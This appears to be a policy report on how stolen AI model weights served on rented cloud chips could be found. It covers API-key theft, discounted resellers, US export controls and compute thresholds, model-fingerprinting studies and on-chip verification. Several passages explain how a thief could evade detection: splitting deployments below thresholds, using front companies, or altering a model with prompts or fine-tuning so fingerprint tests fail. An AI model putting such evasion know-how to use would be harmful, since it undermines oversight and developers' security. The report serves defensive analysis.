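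Criminals also run models on accounts that belong to someone else. In one case from Anthropic's September report, attackers stole companies' API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In another case, an account with a randomly generated email address belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Anthropic traced the operator's logins to proxies, or relay servers, that a banned group of accounts had also used, so its investigation started from a case it already knew.

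Researchers at Okta, an identity security company, found other resellers through advertisements on criminal forums and messaging services. One of them, Poison Claude, charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price. According to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026), its advertisements attributed the low price to pooled cloud accounts that came with free credit, such as $100 from Amazon. A configuration error revealed that it had 881 users. Neither discovery depended on measuring chip activity.

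Covert cryptocurrency mining is an older abuse of cloud accounts. An intruder takes over a company's account, starts as many machines as the account allows, and keeps the coins while the company pays. The company may not notice until it sees the next bill. Providers can also look for connections to known mining services and for the mining itself, a repetitive calculation that most customers have no reason to run. Mining resembles a secret training run more than the use of a stolen model, because the type of job is itself suspicious.

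Stolen credentials and covert mining both leave a victim with an unexpected bill. A thief who runs a stolen model on chips rented under its own company's name, and pays on time, gives nobody a billing problem to report to the provider. The model's developer may not notice either, because the copy runs on other people's machines without disrupting the developer's own service.

Anthropic had advantages that a company renting out chips lacks. All the copied replies came from its own models, and it could examine the requests and compare them across thousands of accounts. Under an IaaS contract, the provider sees neither prompts nor replies. The distillers also needed many false accounts to get past Anthropic's ban on users in China. Someone who already has the weights can choose any provider with suitable chips and may need only one account, so the sudden wave of new accounts that Klein described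 would not occur. Poison Claude also had to advertise to find customers, which an intelligence agency running a stolen model for its own staff would not need to do.

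## Which rules on cloud customers are triggered by training, and which by inference?

A government can only require cloud companies to flag customers based on something the companies can know: who the customers are, how much hardware they rent, or what they do with it. In 2023 and 2024, US officials wrote rules based on what customers do, specifically training. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it can use, so it applies to both training and inference. None of these rules is triggered only by inference.

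### Thresholds built for training

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The reports had to cover the training, who held the weights, and how the company protected them.

A separate duty applied to anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster. The order defined such a cluster as machines in a single data center, joined by networking faster than 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. That is the combined peak speed of roughly 100,000 H100s.

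The cluster definition describes the hardware used for a conventional training run. A company that used 100,000 connected chips only for serving would probably have had to report them too, but someone hosting a stolen model could use far fewer. A developer could also have avoided the cluster report by spreading a training run across distant sites, although the 10²⁶-operation threshold would still have applied to the model.

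Running a stolen model could not have triggered that threshold, which applied only to the operations used to train the model. The original developer had already performed those, and serving the model for ten years would have added nothing to the total.

The order also required the Commerce Department to regulate cloud companies, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering American IaaS providers and foreign resellers of their services. Providers would have had to report, within 15 days, any transaction in which a foreign customer could train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks. They would not have had to report a customer that only ran such a model.

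The proposal also required identity checks, which came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record details such as the customer's address, source of payment and IP addresses. These checks would have been more useful against weight thieves than the training reports, because they applied even to a customer renting one server. But the provider would have kept the records and had no particular reason to show them to anyone.

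Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished its proposed rule, which appears never to have taken effect. He left the 2021 order in place, so the government still has a legal basis for the identity checks.

California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have required operators of large clusters to verify the identity of any customer renting enough computing power to train one of the most expensive models, and to assess whether the customer intended to train one. Because the trigger was the capacity to train, operators would also have had to run these checks on very large inference customers.

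The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and secure the model. The act doesn't require cloud companies to check what their customers run, and no government appears to require them to screen customers by type of job.

### Export controls reach rented chips

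US export controls began with the shipment of goods, and renting out a chip doesn't involve a shipment. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, took the position that they did not cover providing computing power over a network. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That position left open the rental gap that Egan and Heim described.

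In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that partly closed this gap. It warned that a company might need a license to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, and that the models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The press release also mentioned inference (misprinted as "interference"), but the guidance dealt with training. The guidance interpreted existing rules and set no limit on the amount of computing.

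A seller had little chance of learning who the cloud provider's customers were, that they were training models, and what those models were for. A data center's size was easier to check, and the same guidance pointed exporters toward scrutiny of data centers above 10 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, now governs chip sales to China itself. The bureau used to presume it would refuse such sales, but it now reviews applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case if the seller meets a list of conditions.

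Several of the conditions concern remote users. The seller has to describe how the Chinese buyer screens its customers and list any cloud customers located or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. The buyer can't give military or intelligence users remote access. The application must also commit the receiving facility to "manage and limit" the computing it rents out, and BIS specifies that this includes both training and inference.

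The January 2026 rule also bars buyers who rent out the chips, and their cloud customers, from transferring weights trained on those chips to anyone the license doesn't list, unless BIS agrees. This restriction would not cover a stolen American model served on the same chips, because its developer trained it on other hardware. The ban on military users would still apply, but a Chinese software company using the stolen model for its own work would not break that ban.

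### What the November 2026 rule requires

Chinese companies rent most of their foreign computing in countries near China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is mainly about these rentals. The rule requires a license to send advanced chips or servers to any foreign data center if the sender has "knowledge" that the data center gives or will give covered companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity).

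A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China, Russia, Iran and 19 others. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also intends to cover computing rented by a customer based elsewhere if the customer trains models for a company from a listed country or provides models to one. A Singaporean company that rents chips to run a model for a Chinese client could therefore be covered. It is less clear whether answering a Chinese client's requests over the internet amounts to providing that client with a model.

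The requirement applies to data center operators as well as sellers. If an operator starts renting more than 12 million TPP to covered companies after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a license. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this applies even to operators that had no part in importing the chips, and that American operators abroad are not exempt. The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States, since their chips haven't been exported.

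Customer screening provides the evidence of what a chip seller knew. BIS expects the seller to obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks, including whether people or companies in listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers. The National Law Review article describes this as a duty to know one's customer's customers. If a data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. Under the 2024 proposal, the cloud company would have answered directly to the government.

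Operators that were already renting this much to covered companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule's text as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is unclear which existing arrangements get the 90 days, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime.

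BIS also announced a new reading of a 2023 control that requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a listed country. BIS says the phrase has always included a data center where such a company remotely uses more than half of the total computing. As Holland & Knight quotes it, this test has no minimum size, so it could apply to a data center far too small to reach 12 million TPP.

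### What 12 million TPP can train and serve

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. Using 8-bit numbers would double the speed and halve the length, so the TPP would be the same.

The table uses the National Law Review article's figures for each chip. The last column is a calculation from them.

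| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million | One eight-chip server as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 1.1% |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 | 1.4% |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 3.6% |

The 758 H100s fill 95 servers, which would draw just under 1 megawatt at the manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kW each. That is about a tenth of the size that the 2025 guidance singled out for scrutiny. The chips' combined TPP is also less than half of the 26.9 million that one customer could have received each year without a license under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

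BIS describes the rule as limiting access to computing power at a level that "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models." The arithmetic supports this much better for running than for training. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. If a training run used 40 percent of that capacity, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP would take

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

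or between ten and eleven years. Heim and colleagues' estimate of 60,000 H100s for 90 days implies nearly 20 years for 758 chips. Calculating with 8-bit numbers throughout would halve these times, but even five years is too long for a model meant to compete with the best.

A customer at the threshold could still train a smaller model. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text needs 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the standard formula, which would take the customer about eight months. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much quicker.

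The same capacity can serve many users. An H200 server has enough memory for one copy of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so a customer could run 94 copies and stay below the limit. At the two serving rates in the earlier estimates, 12 million TPP supports between about 900 and 39,000 replies at once. A service as busy as Anthropic's internal agents would need roughly 1,900 B300s, which is more than eight times the limit.

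TPP is also a better measure of training capacity than of inference capacity because it leaves out memory speed, which largely limits how fast a model generates text. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 but has more memory and reads it about 40 percent faster, so a customer can serve more inference within the same allowance by renting H200s. The January 2026 rule on sales to China limits memory bandwidth separately, but the 12 million threshold does not account for it.

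Preventing training is still a reason to choose a low threshold, because a developer might try to assemble a large cluster from many data centers that each stay below the limit. Reaching 60,000 H100s would take about 80 such data centers, and Rahman's simulation suggests that splitting a run so widely would waste most of the computing. With a threshold ten times higher, eight data centers would be enough.

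### What counts as one data center

BIS tried to block this kind of splitting by adding together the capacity of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as separate sites whose networks let them pool their machines, shift work among themselves and keep copies of the same data, so that they operate as one. The connection can be purely digital. Sites that jointly train one model and regularly exchange updates would probably qualify, although their owners might not know about each other.

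Copies of a finished model running in separate data centers are a harder case. If one company operates ten data centers and moves a customer's requests among them, the data centers are balancing workloads, and their capacity probably counts together. If the customer rents from ten unrelated companies and distributes the requests itself, the sites balance work in a similar way, but none of the companies controls how the requests are distributed or can easily see it. BIS would have to show that a seller or operator had "knowledge" of the arrangement, which includes being aware of a high probability that it exists. A company that knows about only one of the ten contracts would have a good defense.

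According to WilmerHale, each data center's total counts the access that all covered companies receive there, so a Chinese company renting a few servers may fall under the license requirement because other covered companies there rent hundreds. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to covered companies from the rest.

### A stolen model under these rules

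The November rule depends on the customer's headquarters and ownership, the location of the data center, and the number and type of chips, so BIS can apply it without information about the model. Billing records already show the hardware, so the provider doesn't need a classifier, and disguising the job doesn't help the customer.

The table applies the November rule and the January 2024 proposal to invented cases, as if Commerce had put the proposal into force. In each case, the cloud company is American, since the proposal would not have bound others, and the models are capable enough to meet the proposal's definition.

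| Customer and activity | January 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company trains a model on 60,000 H100s in Malaysia | Identity check and report | License needed |
| Chinese company trains the same model in Virginia | Identity check and report | Not covered |
| Chinese company serves a stolen model on 2,000 H100s in Malaysia | Identity check | License needed |
| Chinese company serves a stolen model on 64 H100s in Malaysia | Identity check | Not covered, unless other tenants raise the total or it uses most of the site |
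| Chinese company serves a stolen model on 200 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites abroad | Identity check at each | Probably not covered |
| Criminal group with no tie to a listed country serves a stolen model anywhere abroad | Identity check | Not covered |

The November rule would cover a Chinese company abroad that uses a stolen model at large scale, whereas the 2024 proposal would have recorded the company only as an ordinary account. This coverage is incidental, because the company would need the same license to serve its own model. A license application would at least give US officials the company's name and the size of its order, and they might have other information about the company. BIS reviews applications case by case, but nothing published so far suggests that applicants must show where their weights came from.

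Most small deployments fall below the rule's threshold. The 64 H100s in the table total 1 million TPP, about 8 percent of the threshold, and the 200 H100s at each of the ten sites reach 26 percent. Even 200 B300s, which are much faster, would reach only 90 percent. If all 2,000 H100s were at a single site, they would total more than two and a half times the threshold.

The November rule doesn't affect thieves from outside the listed countries, whatever they rent, because its ownership checks apply only to those countries. A front company in Singapore with a Chinese owner should fail the checks if the data center traces ownership properly. If the company has convincing papers showing a different owner, the data center can truthfully tell its chip supplier that it checked, which gives the supplier some protection against a charge that it knew about the Chinese owner.

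A Chinese thief can also host the model in the United States, where the November rule doesn't apply. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* says BIS will probably clarify its position on American data centers, and raises the question of whether Chinese labs will start renting in Virginia in the meantime. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would have applied in American data centers.

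An earlier rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, added a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers had not published them. Sending such weights abroad would have required a license. That might have given prosecutors another charge against someone who stole the weights, but a cloud company would have had no way to recognize the stolen file. The November rule removed the control.

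### The exemption that depends on the workload

The November rule has an exemption that does depend on the type of job. An operator needs no license if the covered company uses the computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The definition covers systems designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as software that picks the next video in an app. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes any system that generates new content.

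A provider would struggle to verify this under an IaaS contract. Recommendation and text generation both run on accelerators and both are inference, so Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would give them the same label. Recommenders are often much smaller than the largest language models, which might help the provider tell them apart, but a customer could also run a small language model. The provider can ask for a declaration and perhaps compare it with the memory use and traffic it sees. The word "exclusively" makes verification harder, because a customer would lose the exemption by moving even a small part of a cluster to a language model for a few hours a night.

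How BIS interprets these words may affect a lot of data center capacity. ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centers rented to Chinese companies in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform. According to ChinaTalk, the customer is probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. ByteDance has a use for recommenders and also develops language models. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's podcast, said that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through."

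A thief serving a stolen language model clearly doesn't qualify for the exemption. But a company that had already declared its cluster a recommender system could use that declaration to explain away its hardware order, steady load and many outside users.

### Objections from industry's lawyers

Most of the published criticism comes from law firms that advise chip sellers and cloud companies. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule would have. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites. The low threshold matters to chip sellers and cloud companies because 758 H100s is an ordinary commercial order, and a data center with several medium-sized Chinese customers can exceed it without hosting anything unusual.

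Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that existing contracts may not entitle a data center to the information about its customers' customers that the ownership checks now require. If the data center can't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the red flag before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A provider that promised its customers privacy may therefore have to renegotiate those promises to keep buying chips.

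BIS's new reading of the 2023 control draws the sharpest objections. BIS argues that arrangements it had not challenged for three years were already illegal, and it advises companies that took part to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "significant but contestable". Companies that took part can reasonably argue that they relied on the agency's advice in its 2009 and 2014 opinions.

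WilmerHale also doubts whether BIS has the authority to regulate the renting of computing power at all. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend the law to remote access through cloud services, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. Congress has not passed the bill, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

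BIS answers that it regulates the chips. It describes the November rule as a logical extension of existing hardware controls, and the license applies to an export or to a change in how an operator uses exported equipment. That argument is strongest when a seller ships new chips to a data center that already rents to Chinese companies, and weaker for chips that an operator imported legally years ago and hasn't moved since.

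### What supporters expect

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, calls the November rule a landmark. It estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing and a third of the computing Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. That third corresponds to roughly 1.2 million H100s. These figures come from ChinaTalk's own model, which it describes as illustrative.

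The effect depends mostly on how much of this capacity the rule stops. By ChinaTalk's calculation, each additional 10 percentage points stopped would delay China's frontier computing by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Three data centers in Johor hold 94 percent of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Inspectors could easily visit three sites, but copies of a stolen model could be in any of the hundreds of data centers that rent out a few suitable servers.

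ChinaTalk also welcomes the low threshold because it catches large inference deployments too. In its model, only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, well over twice the BIS limit, are useful for frontier training. A company that steals a model, or copies one through distillation, still needs chips to serve it to many users. Limiting access to those chips makes the theft less valuable even if nobody discovers it.

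That argument holds for a company that wants to sell the stolen model to millions of people. It is much weaker for an intelligence agency or research group that needs a few hundred copies or fewer, because a single site can run about 94 copies without crossing the threshold.

Supporters are less confident about enforcement. ChinaTalk says capacity already reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries, and cites Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and is under US criminal investigation. ChinaTalk also questions whether the Commerce Department will use the powers it now has. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement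 within the government.

ChinaTalk also raises the possibility that Chinese labs will respond to the November rule by trying harder to steal model weights from American labs, which would work against the rule. A lab that can't rent 60,000 chips to train its own model can still run someone else's on a few servers. If the rule succeeds in limiting training, stealing weights will become more valuable because it is the route to a strong model that requires the least hardware. The rule is also least able to catch small deployments of stolen weights.

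## What would make a hosted stolen model easier to find?

The November 2026 rule covers large services that Chinese companies run abroad, but a thief with 64 chips usually falls below its threshold. Finding deployments that small would require information that providers rarely collect or share. Governments could require identity checks on smaller customers or make providers pool their records of customers' rentals. Developers could query suspect services and check the answers for signs of their own model. Chip makers could build hardware that reports or limits what it runs.

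### Checking the identity of smaller customers

Egan and Heim's scheme would have exempted a thief with a single server, because it set the minimum for checks at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had no minimum, so the public comments on it give some idea of what checking every customer would cost.

Commerce estimated that each customer check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, according to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud and web-hosting companies that opposed the proposal. The coalition contrasted this with a 2022 survey in which global banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. One coalition member estimated that a smaller provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a program. A lobby group presented these figures, and a bank's review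 is probably more thorough than the check Commerce had in mind, so the true cost may lie in between.

The earlier example had 100,000 inference accounts, 10 of which hosted a stolen model. Checking all of them would cost $3.9 million at Commerce's price and $50 million to $450 million at the banks' prices. Even if the checks exposed all 10 thieves, each discovery would cost between $390,000 and $45 million.

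Much of the expense comes from the proposal's breadth. The coalition argued that providers would have to verify every customer to know which ones are foreign, and that the definition of IaaS was vague enough to include blogging platforms. Commerce's low estimate was that 25 companies would have to comply, but the census category the coalition considered the closest match contains more than 17,000.

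A rule aimed at stolen models could be much narrower, because a thief needs accelerators to run the model. It could apply only to customers renting at least one recent eight-chip server, which costs about $17,000 a month. If a check cost what banks pay, it would equal 3 to 26 percent of the first month's rent. The coalition itself asked for standards based partly on how much computing power a service offers.

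A narrower rule would also reduce the harm to privacy. The proposal would have made providers keep sensitive records for years, even after a customer closed its account. The coalition was concerned about people who rely on anonymous services under repressive governments, and the Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argued that the checks threatened free speech online. Few such people rent eight-chip servers, but small AI companies would still have to disclose their owners, which providers rarely ask about now.

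There is little evidence that identity checks would work. The coalition cites a presidential advisory committee that concluded in 2023 that they were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers, partly because the market in stolen identities would grow. The committee also said that nobody had shown it a rigorous study of the options, so its conclusion was largely a judgment. Hackers can replace a cheap server quickly, whereas someone serving a large model would have to find more accelerators and copy the weights again. Identity checks might therefore deter weight thieves somewhat more than hackers.

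The records would still miss a front company with genuine papers, an intruder using another company's account, and anyone renting in a country without the rule. They would be most useful to investigators who had already found one account hosting the stolen model and wanted to know who was behind it.

### Adding up what a customer rents

A customer who needs 2,000 chips can rent 200 from each of ten companies, and each company sees an ordinary order. Ansari rates providers' billing records as usable for monitoring today but considers identity checks less ready, because a customer turned away by one provider can split its work among others. A shared register would combine the billing records from different providers.

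Providers would have to report each customer's legal name, company registration number and beneficial owners, along with the type and number of chips and the rental dates. Whoever ran the register could convert the chips to TPP and add them up. If the 2,000 chips were H100s, ten orders that are each below the November threshold would add up to a total well above it.

How much the register would show depends on the smallest order that providers must report. With a minimum of 1 million TPP, a customer could rent seven eight-chip H100 servers from each of 36 providers and have about 2,000 chips without appearing in the register. Lowering the minimum to one server would close this gap, but the register would then include almost every small company that runs its own model.

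A data center's owner may know only the reseller that rents its machines, not the reseller's customers, and the coalition told Commerce that resellers guard their customer lists as valuable assets. Resellers could report directly to the register instead of to their suppliers. The suppliers would then have to label resellers' orders to avoid counting the same chips twice.

Confidentiality is a bigger problem, because the register would show how much computing every AI developer rents, from whom, and when it is expanding, information that its competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would like to have. Providers could not run the register without seeing each other's customers, and Egan and Heim noted that antitrust law might prevent such sharing. A government agency or independent body would probably have to run it.

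Providers could hide the names by replacing each registration number with a code, using a secret key that produces the same code at every provider. The register's operator would add up the chips under each code and ask for a name only if the total passed a limit. Providers would have to keep the key from the operator, because company numbers are often public and anyone with the key could use them to work out companies' codes. Codes also have to match exactly, so a different spelling of an owner's name would hide the link between two companies.

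No government appears to run such a register, so its error rate is unknown. Reporting should be cheap because providers already bill by the chip-hour. Most of the expense would come from verifying owners and protecting the data.

The register would expose a split training run much more readily than a stolen model, because honest companies that use several clouds would also have large inference totals. Sixty-four chips in one account would look the same with or without the register, and a thief who used a different front company at each provider would still appear to be several small customers.

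### Questioning a suspect service

If the thief sells access to the model, the developer can become a customer and test it. Models have habits that persist across conversations. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) asked 94 models to name things such as a smell or a poet in one word, and counted how often each model gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the method calculates how likely each of the 94 would be to give the same answers and picks the most likely one.

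Suppose one model answered "petrichor" in six of eight samples and another never did. The method adds 0.1 to every count so that a missing answer doesn't rule a model out. With 20 possible answers, this raises the total count from 8 to 10, so the first model's probability is 6.1 ÷ 10, or 61 percent, and the second's is 0.1 ÷ 10, or 1 percent. A single "petrichor" makes the first model 61 times as likely as the second, and the answers to further questions multiply these odds.

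Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DistDNA*, compared the meaning of whole replies to 20 prompts, each repeated four times. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked for random numbers, colors and coin flips in four languages, and tested whether a service was running one particular model. This is close to what a developer would want to know when looking for its own stolen model. Bruckner reports an equal error rate, the error rate when the cut-off is set so that the test rejects genuine matches as often as it accepts false ones.

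| Study | Task | Answers needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | Pick the exact model from 94 | 40 | 92.5% correct |
| Parikh | Pick the exact model from 94 | 96 | 98.4% correct |
| Hu and colleagues | Pick the exact model from 115 | 80 | 81.3% correct, or 89.9% with a trained classifier |
| Bruckner | Confirm or reject one model, tested on 165 | About 120 | 10.6% equal error rate |
| Bruckner | Confirm or reject one model, tested on 165 | About 600 | 7.3% equal error rate |

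Bruckner tested all 165 models for $34.44, or about 21 cents each. The developer sees only the replies to its own questions, so the test doesn't intrude on other customers.

Parikh's method has already identified a mislabelled model on a commercial platform. Of 96 services offering open models through the marketplace OpenRouter, 92 matched the model they advertised. One service advertised as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers like those of Google's Gemma 4, identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and billed for exactly as many input tokens as Gemma 4 would have. The provider said it was serving Meta's official release but did not explain the token counts. The service had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October 2026.

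These accuracy figures would probably be lower for stolen models. In the Parikh and Hu tests, the right answer was always among the candidates, and Parikh did not test whether the method could tell when a model was not on its list. If a developer used Bruckner's longer test, with its 7.3 percent error rate, on 1,000 services, one of which was running its stolen model, about 73 honest services would match too. More questions of the same kind would help only a little, since going from 120 answers to 600 lowered the error rate by 3.3 points.

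*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) reports scores that perfectly separated six pairs of related models from six unrelated pairs. However, the researchers had used those same pairs to develop the test, and the paper warns that such a result does not validate the cut-off. One related pair's score ranged from 0.67 to 1 over three repeats.

The thief also has an easier task than the dishonest providers these studies had in mind. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model has to imitate the expensive one, which Bruckner argues is nearly as hard as running it. A thief only has to make the stolen model answer differently from the original. Parikh found that a one-line system prompt, an instruction the model reads before each question, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points. Parikh also cites a study in which one sentence about tone cut another method's detection score from 0.978 to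 0.547.

Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, has a similar effect. Hu and colleagues found that lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 changed the replies about as much as switching to another model in the same family, so they recorded each model at several settings. A developer could do the same with its own model, but to avoid a match, a thief could fine-tune the stolen copy or send familiar test questions to a different model.

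The developer also has to find the service before it can question the model. A thief running agents for its own staff has no reason to let outsiders query them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks on public AI products would likewise miss disinformation or hacking operations that keep their models private.

### Hardware that reports what it runs

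A private service still has to run on someone's chips, so the chips could supply the evidence. In a RAND working paper on how countries could verify each other's compliance with an AI treaty, Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification, each meant to work if the others failed. The paper drew on 18 expert interviews and was not formally peer reviewed.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness | Could it catch a small deployment? |
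|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Unsolved technical problems | Possibly |
| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with what the owner declared | Needs new devices, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Possibly |
| Sensors | Power meters estimate total computing, and inspectors repeat some of the work | Unsolved technical problems | Unlikely, because it would fall within the margin of error |
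| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Ready to use | Unlikely, because few people need to know |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Has precedents | Unlikely, because few people need to know |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect information on their own | Has precedents | Unlikely to be reliable, because few people need to know |

Baker and colleagues designed the layers for activities that use thousands of chips for months. They expect that cheaters could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that are ready now are therefore the least suited to finding a small group running a stolen model.

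A chip could in principle calculate a short code from the weights in its memory and compare it with a list of codes for stolen models. Changing a single weight would change the code, so this would catch only careless thieves. Running test questions inside a protected part of the chip would be harder to evade, because the customer could not redirect the questions to another model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes similar technology that would let auditors test a model without seeing its weights. Running the developer's test this way would extend it to private services, if the law required customers to permit it and the test still worked on altered models.

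O'Gara and colleagues also review chips that prove their location and chips that stop working until the owner obtains a new license. A license could limit inference as well as training, but the issuer would still have to decide whether the applicant had stolen the model. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such powers could lead to surveillance and give a few people or organizations too much control.

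These changes would take years. O'Gara and colleagues expect major changes to chip designs to take several years to reach production. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and 4 more years before enough chips have them. A thief could also keep using older chips. DeepSeek's V4-Flash, for example, already runs on four accelerators of a type introduced in 2021.

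### Limits on the links between chips

Another proposal in O'Gara and colleagues' review would limit how chips connect. Manufacturers could sell chips in fixed groups, called pods, with fast links inside and only a slow connection to the outside. Alternatively, chips could identify each other cryptographically and block further connections once the group reached an authorized size. Both versions are meant to prevent large training clusters without affecting smaller jobs.

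If each pod had eight chips and a 1 Gbit/s outside connection, a busy server's replies would use about 24 Mbit/s, or 2.4 percent of the connection's capacity. Loading V4-Pro's 800 GB of weights would take a little under two hours, but the operator would do it only once. A developer training a 70-billion-weight model with one copy in each pod would have to send 140 to 280 GB from each copy at every step. That would take 19 to 37 minutes, compared with ten seconds for the whole step on an ordinary cluster.

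Low-communication training would weaken the limit, as O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge. Exchanging data every 100 steps would reduce average traffic to between 1.1 and 2.2 Gbit/s, which is still slightly too much. Also compressing the data 146-fold, as the Covenant-72B team did, would cut it to about 15 Mbit/s or less. But a run on 60,000 chips would consist of 7,500 pods and would probably waste far more computing than the 34-site run in Rahman's simulation.

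Small pods would also make some legitimate services less efficient. Large mixture-of-experts models run best across 72 chips or more, so the designers might have to choose bigger pods to avoid penalizing companies that serve these models.

The limit would not make a stolen model easier to find. One pod could hold a complete replica of V4-Pro, and a thief who wanted more replicas could use more pods. The limit would also hinder training far more than serving, which could make stealing finished weights more attractive, as the November rule might.

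### Guarding the weights or the supply of chips

All four approaches miss a careful thief with a few servers and no outside customers. O'Gara and colleagues argue that hardware is a good point of control because it is physical, whereas people can copy data and algorithms anywhere. People can copy stolen weights too, and nobody can be sure of having recovered every copy, so the most effective time to act is before the theft.

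The developer is also better placed to act, because it can keep the weights on a few guarded servers, while a thief can choose among hundreds of cloud providers. Preventing the theft also stops every later use of the weights, including in private services and on the thief's own chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually encrypt weights so that only approved chips could decrypt them, which would make a stolen file useless elsewhere. This depends on the same immature hardware as their first layer.

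Limiting the supply of chips reduces what a thief can do with the weights even if nobody discovers the theft. Like the November rule, it would constrain a large operation but hardly affect someone who needed one server, because eight chips are easy to rent or smuggle.

The leaks that RAND counted show that prevention sometimes fails, and someone then has to look for the stolen copy. The search is much easier if the developer knows about the theft, because it can tell providers when the theft happened and how large the file is, and give investigators a record of how the model typically responds.

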